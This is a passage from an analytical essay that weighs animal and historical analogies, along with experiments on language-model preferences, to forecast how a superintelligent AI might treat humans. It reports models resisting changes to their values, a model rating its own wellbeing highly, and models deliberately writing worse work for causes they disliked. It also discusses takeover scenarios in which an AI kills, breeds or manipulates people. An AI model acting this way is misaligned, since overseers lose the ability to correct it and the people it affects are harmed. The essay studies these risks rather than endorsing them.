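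Another commenter pointed out that people communicate with many animals and put them to work, but almost always own them instead of trading with them. Lassie gets treats for her work, however much her trainer earns from it. Beekeepers artificially inseminate queens, calm hives with smoke, and replace the honey they take with corn syrup. An animal that can follow instructions is more useful, but that can be as much a reason to own it as to trade with it. Grace has shown that the ant comparison is a poor one, but a more capable AI might still own humans instead of trading with them.

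### What an indifferent AI would take

Ants have fared reasonably well under human indifference. There are roughly 20 quadrillion of them, or about 2.5 million for every person. Humans might fare worse under an indifferent AI, because they need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate, while an ant colony can live under a pavement.

Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. It defends the view, which he shares with Yudkowsky, that an AI with no concern for humans would use up the resources they live on. People often object that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. Soares replies that the AI could take both, provided that it got more energy from the Earth than it spent extracting it. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. Humans who had built one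 superintelligence might also build a rival, and getting rid of them could be easier than watching them forever.

Soares estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground would release about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. That is roughly right for an average piece of land. But all the living matter on Earth contains only about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day and a half.

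The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commented that such gains are too small to determine whether an AI would kill humans. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by about a month. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving nature, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a very slight concern for humans, or a slight dislike of them, would therefore matter more to an AI's decision than the gain from killing them.

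Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people. He reasoned that AIs at war with one another might grab whatever they could, a fairly weak AI might kill people to win, or an AI might have some particular plan for the Earth. Soares replied that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but might then keep an altered version of them. He compared this to people who preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

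The two agree that an AI with no concern for humans would probably kill them, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to lack that concern. The ant analogy doesn't help answer that question, because hardly anybody cares about ants.

### Farm animals

Farm animals are very numerous because people have a use for them. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. The figures below are rounded from United Nations data for 2023.

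| Animal | Killed in a year | Usual age at slaughter | Possible lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 76 billion | 5–7 weeks (meat breeds) | 5–8 years |
| Pigs | 1.5 billion | About 6 months | 15–20 years |
| Cattle | 310 million | 1–2 years (beef breeds) | 15–20 years |

Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's livestock and other domestic mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes, humans 390 million, and all wild mammals 60 million, most of it in the sea.

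The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the treatment of animals, estimates that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that their legs and hearts often can't support the growth. A modern bird weighs 4.2 kilograms at eight weeks, compared with 0.9 kilograms for a 1957 breed on the same feed. Hatcheries kill about 7 billion male chicks a year because the males lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Many sows spend their pregnancies in crates too narrow to turn round in. Samuel Butler's reassurance that people on the whole treat their cattle and sheep kindly would be hard to defend today.

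In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that anyone who wonders how superintelligent beings might treat ordinary people should start with how people treat animals. He grants that the analogy is imperfect but thinks it is the best we can observe. He also distinguishes the success of a species from the welfare of its members. A calf still has the needs that helped its wild ancestors survive, such as staying close to its mother and playing with other calves, but a farmer can ignore those needs and still get the milk and meat. By the same logic, an AI that had a use for people might meet only the needs that affected their output.

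It is hard to see what use a more capable AI would have for humans. People farm cattle for food, which an AI does not need, and it would have better sources of work and energy than human bodies. Soares suggests that even cows are safe only until someone can make meat more efficiently without them, and that their numbers might then collapse as horse numbers did.

Harari's comparison is more useful as evidence of how concern for animals affects their treatment. Many people who buy cheap chicken would sincerely say they dislike cruelty to animals, and they sometimes act on it. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012, and in 2018 about 63 percent of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens. But most people stop acting on their concern when better treatment costs much more. If an AI cared about humans as shoppers care about hens, how well it treated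 them would depend on the cost, which might be negligible to a rich enough AI.

### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote *TASRA*, describes the *gorilla problem*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Most people have little use for gorillas, but people want the forests where gorillas live. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

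The gorilla comparison is about who has control, and it doesn't settle how the party in control will behave. Humans have treated different gorilla populations very differently. Mountain gorillas increased from about 620 in 1989 to more than 1,000 because armed rangers protect them and vets treat individual animals. This protection is partly a business, since foreign tourists pay Rwanda $1,500 each to spend an hour with them. Grauer's gorillas, in eastern Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to perhaps 6,800. War spread guns through their forests, and miners digging for metals used in phones and other electronics hunted them for food. The people who bought the phones didn't want this to happen. There are still over 300,000 western lowland gorillas, but their number has been falling by about 2.7 percent a year, fast enough to halve it every 26 years.

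Wildlife in general shows the same mixture. Governments now protect about 17.6 percent of the world's land and 8.4 percent of its seas, but farms take up nearly half of all habitable land. People cleared almost 11 million hectares of forest a year between 2015 and 2025, which is at least less than the 17.6 million a year of the 1990s. The conservation group WWF tracks thousands of populations of wild vertebrates and finds that they shrank by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2020. (This is an average across populations, so it does not mean that 73 percent of all animals disappeared.)

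These losses seem to count against Christiano's argument. The world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conservation in 2019, about 0.15 percent of its output. That share is more than a billion times the trillionth he mentions, and it didn't stop the decline. But humans had no other planet to farm. They would have had to give up a large part of their food to leave every forest standing, whereas an AI that could use the rest of the solar system would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. An AI still confined to the Earth would be in much the same position as human farmers.

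Conservation also tends to protect species more than individuals. Mountain gorillas, a conservation success, live in two patches of forest totalling about 800 square kilometres, roughly the size of New York City. An AI whose only goal was to prevent human extinction could achieve it by keeping a few thousand people alive.

### Pets and selective breeding

Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, slightly more than the world spent on conservation in 2019. Pets show that a more intelligent species can give a great deal to a weaker one that does no work for it, but humans have also changed the animals that receive this affection. Over at least 15,000 years, they have bred wolves into dogs that suit human households.

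Breeding works by choosing which animals become parents. In a standard formula, the change from one generation to the next is

change = heritability × selection

where "selection" is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and "heritability" is the share of the variation that comes from genes. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev tried this on farmed silver foxes from 1959. His team tested each fox's reaction to people and let roughly the tamest tenth breed. About 35 percent of the variation in tameness was genetic, so if the chosen parents were 2 points tamer than average, their pups would be about 0.7 points tamer. Some fourth-generation pups wagged their tails at people. By the tenth generation, 18 percent eagerly sought human company, whining for attention and licking the staff, and some had developed floppy ears.

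Breeders select for traits that owners like, even when those traits harm the animal. Vets deliver more than 80 percent of French bulldog litters by Caesarean section, because the puppies are bred to have large heads that don't fit through their mothers' hips. Most American owners also have their dogs neutered.

An AI that was fond of people might like particular things about them, such as their gratitude or jokes, and breed or edit them to have more of these traits and fewer of the ones it found tiresome. This is what Soares means by an altered version of humanity. The altered people need not be unhappy. Many dogs seem very contented, and Belyaev's foxes were less afraid of people than their ancestors had been. But few people would want their grandchildren to differ from them as a French bulldog differs from a wolf.

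Most of the world's dogs, perhaps three-quarters, aren't closely supervised pets. They live around villages and rubbish tips, and in many places people chase, poison or shoot them. Even in the United States, shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. They killed more than 12 million a year in the 1970s, so concern for these animals has grown a great deal within a lifetime.

### Hinton's mother and baby

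Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared AI to a "cute tiger cub". He said people should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed a different relationship, with AI as the mother and humanity as her baby.

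Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports a speech in which Hinton said he expects any clever AI to acquire two further goals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks attempts to keep it submissive will fail, because it will be able to manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", though he doesn't know how.

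An AI that could rewrite its own code could presumably delete a maternal instinct toward people. Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts even if it made their lives easier (Zhao, 2025). A mother who loves her child would judge that offer by what it would do to the child, so the argument works only if the AI already cares about people before it gets the choice. Hinton has sounded less sure lately, questioning in October 2026 whether developers could make a protective disposition last in a system that modified itself (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026).

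Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and old friend of Hinton's, told CNN that this was "the wrong way to frame it", because people should never give up their dignity and agency. Her objection has some force even if the plan works, because mothers normally raise babies to manage without them, while humans living under a superintelligence might never become independent. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, wanted simple hard-wired rules, including empathy and submission to humans, according to illuminem.

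Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the metaphor sexist for treating care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine might not need hormones to behave protectively, but biology is a large part of why mothers do so reliably, and an AI would need something else to make it reliable.

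Human mothers are also less reliable than Hinton's argument suggests. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* (Hrdy, 2001) reports that of the 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780, 20,000 were nursed by women other than their mothers. Families sent most of them to wet-nurses in the countryside. Of the babies whose parents arranged this through the official bureau, 60 to 70 percent survived, compared with about 80 percent of those whose mothers breastfed them. Many of the mothers were married women whose work kept a family business running, such as a butcher's shop. Hrdy, an anthropologist, thinks that maternal instincts are real but that mothers' commitment varies with their circumstances. A superintelligence would be under less pressure than these mothers, but Hinton said only that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct, and even one without it might do great harm.

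In November 2025, Hinton was asked whether anyone had begun work on the proposal and said, "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tries it in a tiny simulated world, where the AI starts out as the child. This program can bring water to thirsty people or earn rewards from a task of its own. A second program, the "mother", blocks harmful choices and teaches the first to judge them for itself, then leaves.

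Whether the program helps depends on how it combines that judgement with its own rewards. Suppose it multiplies the two. Helping is worth 3 to it and is fully acceptable, so helping scores 3 × 1 = 3. Ignoring the thirsty person has an acceptability of 0.2. If the program's own task is worth 10, ignoring the person scores 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the program helps. If the task is worth 100, ignoring the person scores 20, and the person goes thirsty. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes harmful options before the program compares rewards, so even a very large reward can't lead it to choose one. Programs with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials.

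Shoppers' concern for hens works more like the multiplication than the veto, and some Parisian parents' concern for their babies apparently did too. The veto is sturdier, but it worked because the program could not remove it. Balogh has no general result on whether a program would choose to keep the veto, which is the part of Hinton's proposal that matters most for a superintelligence.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

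An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, uses the animal record to argue that a powerful AI with goals of its own would probably not destroy or subjugate humans. Its author sorts most relations between species into three kinds:

- In *mutualism*, both sides gain. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away.
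- In *conflict avoidance*, each side could hurt the other but finds it cheaper to keep its distance, as swimmers do with jellyfish.
- In *indifference*, the stronger side pays no attention, as with humans and plankton.

The author concedes that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species, but thinks such catastrophes are a small share of all cases. That may be true across all species on Earth, but most of them are small creatures living where people don't want to build or farm. The animals most like humans in their size and needs have fared much worse. All seven species of non-human great ape are endangered or critically endangered. About two-thirds of large land mammal genera died out between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and hunting was a likely cause of many of these losses. The Neanderthals also died out, for reasons scientists still dispute.

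The essay also treats domestication as a tolerable result. It gives the example of Bengal cats, which no longer have to find their own food, but does not discuss chickens, which are also domesticated.

Its most interesting argument is that greater power shouldn't make destruction more likely, because it makes others easier to avoid as well as easier to kill. This leaves out what the stronger party gains once the others are gone. Suppose an AI needs 50 units of effort to remove some people and 20 to work around them, and their land is worth 10 units to it. Removing them would leave the AI 40 units worse off and working around them only 20, so it works around them. Suppose the AI then becomes capable enough to do either with a tenth of the effort, but no more hostile. Working around them now takes 2 units, while removing them takes 5 and brings in land worth 10, so the AI gains 5 by removing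 them.

If the land were worth nothing to it, the AI would do better to leave the people there alone, however powerful it became. This may be why better technology poses little threat to jellyfish but a great threat to forest animals. The AI would also leave the people alone if it cared enough about them to count harm to them as a loss of 30, and becoming more capable would not by itself reduce that loss.

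## How far past cases can support a forecast about AI

The most ambitious use of history in this debate is *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on thirteen risks that the economist James Miller published on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2026. Most of its past cases concern subjects other than conquest, such as bad incentives, parasites, arms races, rebellious mercenaries and institutions that drift from their founders' aims.

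A catalogue like this can show that something is possible. Miller's ten cases of hired forces disobeying the people who paid them include the Praetorian Guard, which auctioned off the Roman throne, and the Wagner Group, whose columns drove towards Moscow in 2023. Any one of these cases is enough to refute the claim that a hired force will always obey the people who pay it.

Past cases can also show that a pattern recurs in places that have little else in common. Buyers of milk powder in China once judged protein content by testing for nitrogen, so suppliers watered down the milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. About 300,000 babies fell ill in 2008. Spice traders in Bangladesh dusted turmeric with a lead pigment because buyers took bright yellow as a sign of quality. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American firms learned which features earned high ratings from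 the credit rating agencies' models, and packaged risky mortgages to have them. Buyers in all three markets paid for a measurable stand-in for quality, and sellers found the stand-in cheaper to produce than quality itself. Developers also train AI by rewarding measurable stand-ins, which makes this one of Miller's strongest comparisons.

Miller's list of disloyal soldiers can't show how often such disloyalty occurs. It leaves out the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506. When the army of Emperor Charles V sacked Rome in 1527, 147 of the 189 guards died while Pope Clement VII escaped. The attackers were unpaid soldiers who had mutinied, so the same event includes examples of both loyalty and disloyalty. Miller concludes that people are now taking on a role that history has shown to be deadly. To establish that, he would need to count the rulers whose hired soldiers stayed loyal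 as well as those whose soldiers did not.

### Choosing cases after the event

Suppose rulers have hired private or foreign soldiers 10,000 times. A historian would have 100 betrayals to choose from if the soldiers turned on their employer 1% of the time, and 5,000 if they did so half the time. Ten vivid examples are easy to find either way, so reading them should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. Miller says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, which makes such examples even easier to find. A language model could presumably list mercenaries who died for their employers just as quickly.

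Knowing an outcome also makes it look more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, also rated that outcome more likely. People who compare humans with horses today know what happened to the horses, so that outcome can look more predictable to them than it was for the readers of *Prairie Farmer* in 1915.

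One remedy is to decide which kinds of cases count before looking at how they ended, and then to count them all. Restall did something like this when he compared the failed Spanish expeditions with the two famous successes. Kokotajlo writes down his forecasts before reading further, which similarly helps with hindsight. But even with a fair rule, we can only count cases that somebody recorded, and expeditions that disappeared left fewer records than successful ones.

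Optimists also choose which cases to cite. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) review the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, including that humanity has always adapted to change before. They reply that history is an unreliable basis for such reassurance. They direct this objection only at sceptics, but it applies equally to Miller, though weak historical evidence of danger is not evidence of safety. They also fairly point out that people can prepare for things that are hard to predict.

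### Which past cases count as similar

Counting cases requires a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn explained in *The Logic of Chance* why choosing one is hard. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, yet they support opposite conclusions about an English patient with tuberculosis. Data on English people with tuberculosis would resolve the conflict, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligences.

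Psychologists call forecasting from a reference class the *outside view*, and it works well for routine projects. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 56. They would have predicted better by ignoring the details of their own plans and asking how long earlier students had needed.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied the outside view to machine intelligence in 2008. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. If machine intelligence brought a change of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

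Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog with Hanson, thought the method was unsuitable here. It works for theses because they are much alike, so a new one will probably turn out as earlier ones did, but farming and industry had quite different causes, and neither involved a mind that could redesign itself. Hanson replied in 2008 that new theories are too easy to invent, and that he preferred to rely on concepts other people had already tested on many familiar cases. In his 2010 essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people often use the phrase to end an argument, with each side insisting on its own reference class.

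Each was right about the other's weak point. Two past changes are a very small sample, and Yudkowsky's theory of self-improving machines had no track record. They were arguing about speed, and the choice of reference class matters even more when the question is how AI would treat people.

| What superintelligence might count as | Past cases | How the less capable side fared |
|---|---|---|
| A labour-saving machine | Power looms, tractors | Most displaced people found other work, and most horses did not |
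| A stronger people arriving in someone else's country | The Spanish in Mexico, the British in Australia | Lost much of their land, and most of them died |
| A cleverer species | Humans among dogs, gorillas and chickens | Anything from devoted care to factory farms |
| A younger generation | Workers and retired people | Mostly kept their property and received some care |

Hanson favours something like the bottom row. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by computer copies of human minds, he compares ordinary humans to retirees. Workers could rob retirees but mostly don't, partly because that would weaken laws they rely on themselves. The comparison is reasonable for copies of human minds but less reassuring about other kinds of AI, because they don't expect to become human the way workers expect to grow old.

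If a forecaster gave each of the four rows equal weight and averaged the results, the answer would depend mostly on which rows somebody had thought of.

### Whether the cause carries over

Philosophers of science can judge comparisons without counting them. Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), sorted the features of two cases into those they share, those that differ, and those nobody has checked yet. She allowed differences as long as they did not include whatever produced the result in the source case. Paul Bartha developed a stricter test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). It requires an argument by analogy to explain how the shared features led to the result in the source case and to give some reason to think they could do the same in the target case. A difference counts against the argument only if it would break that connection.

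For the American farm horse, the connection went roughly like this:

1. Farmers kept horses mainly for their work.
2. Engines came to do nearly all of that work for less.
3. Horses could neither feed themselves on land of their own nor influence what farmers decided.
4. Hardly any farmer cared enough about horses to go on breeding and feeding new ones.

The first step doesn't fit people today, because no AI keeps them. A superintelligence would by definition repeat the second step for mental work, and good robots would repeat it for physical work. The third would fit only after an AI had taken power, since people now control their own farmland. A forecaster is trying to find out whether the fourth would fit. The horse comparison therefore gives decent support to the forecast that people who depended on an AI would be in trouble if it neither needed them nor cared about them, but hardly any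 to the forecast that an AI would not care.

Bartha's test works only when people know what caused the result, and for many of these cases they don't. Messinger and Trembath think substitutes made it possible to protect whales, while York credits governments. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Anyone who applies such a case to AI first has to take a side in the dispute over its cause.

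### Counting the same evidence twice

Several weak cases can add up to a strong argument if they are independent. Suppose someone thinks a superintelligence is as likely to treat people badly as well, which is odds of 1 to 1. They then learn of a case whose outcome was twice as likely if powerful beings generally mistreat weaker ones than if they don't. The odds of bad treatment double to 2 to 1. How far four more such cases should move them depends on how much new evidence each one adds.

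| How the five cases are related | Calculation | Odds of bad treatment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Each later case adds a little | 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | About 4 to 1 | 81% |
| All five reflect one cause | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The cases in this debate are closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, and both served the same Crown, carried the same kinds of weapons and benefited from the same diseases. The same improvements in engines displaced horses on thousands of farms.

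More basically, these cases are not independent, because the stronger party in nearly all of them was human. The horse, the whale, the gorilla, the hen and the Aboriginal stockman all had to deal with members of one species, mostly within the past 500 years. If something peculiar to human psychology or markets leads people to neglect whatever stops being useful, a hundred more cases would only confirm that fact about people. Affection for dogs may also be peculiar to humans, so this problem weakens the hopeful cases as much as the frightening ones.

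How well historical cases support a forecast about AI depends on how human an AI's motives turn out to be. Machines that learn from people may pick up some of their habits.

### People make the AI

Humans design and train AI, whereas horses had no part in designing the tractor and whales did not choose the values of Norwegian whalers. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and then train it further by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. If horses had been able to shape the values of the first tractor buyers in a similar way, people would have less reason to treat what happened to horses as a warning about AI.

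This is the most important general difference between past cases and AI, because it bears directly on whether the stronger party cares about the weaker one. It doesn't guarantee a good result, since people have written defences of slavery and manuals for keeping hens in cages as well as a great deal about loving their children and helping strangers.

The usual reply is that training doesn't reliably produce the values the trainers want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had more surviving children, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Miller's catalogue includes the same example. This argument is also an analogy. One weakness is that natural selection has no foresight and cannot detect mistakes, whereas developers can test a model and train it again, though they can correct only the faults they find.

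Miller's best case on this point is the Janissaries, the infantry of the Ottoman sultans. The Ottomans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, raised them in barracks and made them legally the sultan's slaves, so that they would be loyal only to him. For generations this produced disciplined soldiers. But over time the corps acquired wealth, privileges and local ties in Istanbul, and began to defend its own interests. Janissaries killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and later blocked army reforms, until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

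The Ottomans' training of boys as soldiers evidently worked for a long time, then failed as the soldiers' circumstances changed. AI developers have one advantage over the sultans, because a model begins without the needs and attachments that the boys brought with them and that training could not remove. But the sultans had some idea of what the boys were thinking, because they had once been boys themselves.

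### Asking the models

With AI systems already in use, people can also look for unintended values directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this by making models choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as AIs gaining the right to own property, and showed them to 23 language models two at a time. The models had to say which they would prefer. The researchers then gave each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

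Probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ uses the normal bell curve to convert a gap between scores into a probability. If x scores one point higher than y and each has a σ² of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. A formula like this fits well only if the choices are consistent. The largest models' choices were consistent, with circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 percent of the time.

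To compare the value of lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each country:

Score = a × ln(number of lives) + b

Suppose a model scores saving N lives as a × ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for both Japan and the United States but b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Saving one Japanese life then scores as much as saving ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. "Utility Engineering" found roughly that rate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

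Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force. Models from different companies became more alike as they grew, so Mazeika and colleagues suspect that these values come from the text the companies all train on. No developer would have chosen to value one Japanese person as much as ten Americans, so the result seems to support the view that training produces values nobody intended.

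### How firm those preferences are

Critics of the experiment doubt that GPT-4o has any such exchange rate. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same model on 11 countries with two rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had no midpoint, but when it was offered a midpoint labelled "No preference", it chose that every time. The format therefore matters a great deal, but the result may not show that the model values everyone equally, since Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that it can deny its preferences when asked directly. The scores were also average ratings, which cannot directly refute a trade of ten lives for one.

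A reader reran part of the original experiment on GPT-4o and found that its choices implied an exchange rate of about six American lives to one Japanese life. When the reader reworded both options to state who would die as well as who would be saved, the rate fell to 1.7. The original question was which state of the world the model would prefer, and the reader suspects that models interpret this as which piece of news they would rather hear. In a smaller model, the reader also found that "you" scored far higher than "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". Some of the apparent selfishness may therefore arise because the model does not interpret "you" as an AI.

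The lead researcher replied that the two wordings describe different situations, but agreed that models don't have a single set of values that holds everywhere. He added that the exchange rates move much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how much the setting matters. They put such choices to five models that were also doing an ordinary job, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a script for a video blog. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed from job to job, so a model that preferred curing Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war did so everywhere. But for the median pair of outcomes, the rate of exchange was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. (They divide one outcome's score by another's, which exaggerates the swings when a score is close to zero,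 so the median is more trustworthy than the extremes.)

In their most striking example, they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to weigh preventing one death, in each of seven regions of the world, against preventing AI self-modification. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing self-modification as more important for six of the seven regions. When writing a video script, it did so for two, and in the other three settings it did so for none.

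A preference may also have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured which lives and policies seven models preferred, then had the models write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was for preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would give. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time, so they were able to do better work.

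This makes it hard to believe that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities is a goal it would pursue. But in the same experiment, the models wrote worse when the prize money would go to something plainly harmful than when there was no cause at all, and their work won only 40.5 percent of the comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. So in this test, the values that developers seem to have instilled on purpose changed the models' behaviour, while the accidental ones did not. That is mildly encouraging about training, though it is less encouraging that the models handed in poorer work when they could have refused.

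### What tests of today's models leave open

All of these models were answering people who could retrain them or switch them off. Good behaviour under those conditions doesn't show how an AI would act if it no longer depended on anyone, just as a carter feeding a healthy horse doesn't show how he would treat it once it could no longer work. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and change its answers.

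It is also unclear how the results change as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more consistent preferences. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting and the smallest model was the least. Both findings could be true, since a stronger AI might have very consistent preferences within each setting but different preferences across settings. In that case, the main concern would be the setting where it holds power over people, which nobody has tested.

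Reasoning from current models to a superintelligence is itself an argument by analogy. By Bartha's standard, current models are a better source case than the horse, because a superintelligence would probably also learn from human writing and from rewards. But they are a worse source case than farmers, conquistadors and sultans, who had power over others, as today's models do not.

### How comparisons sway policy

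A comparison can influence people even when it is poor evidence. Lowenstein uses horses to argue for slowing or stopping AI development. Hinton's comparison to a mother and baby leads him to call for AIs with maternal instincts, and Salib and Goldstein's interest in trade leads them to propose legal rights for AIs.

*AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas for the research institute LawAI, lists 55 ways of describing AI, including as a tool, a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, the new electricity and humanity's "mind children". Maas argues that such descriptions affect what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems governments take up and how courts rule. In a lawsuit over image generators, for example, artists called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Some commentators replied that the programs are more like an art inspector who takes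 every possible measurement of a picture, a comparison that would make it much harder to call the training copyright infringement.

The effect has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read descriptions of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "virus" description were more open to policies like those used in public health, but most still wanted tougher policing.

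Maas also thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That view is sensible for a judge who has to fit AI into a legal category, but it doesn't work for forecasts. If someone predicts that AI will do to people what engines did to horses, events can prove them wrong.

Research on these comparisons has grown quickly. Making Science Public (2025), a blog about science and language, counted dozens of new papers on metaphors for AI within about a year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss,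 and helps people avoid repeating plans that failed. One such plan was the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

Borrowing a concept or a bold idea does not require the two technologies to be alike, so Hatz is right about those uses. But a warning, such as the failure of the 1946 plan, applies to AI only if whatever caused the failure is present again, so Bartha's test applies to it. There was also only one Cold War, as several of the works acknowledge, so nobody can check how often such plans fail.

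The review has its own selection problem. Hatz included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so it is unsurprising that most of them found the comparison useful. Hatz also notes that early studies compared AI with the race to build the first bomb, while more recent ones draw on the treaties and inspections that came decades later. AI may be changing too quickly for researchers to work out which period it resembles.
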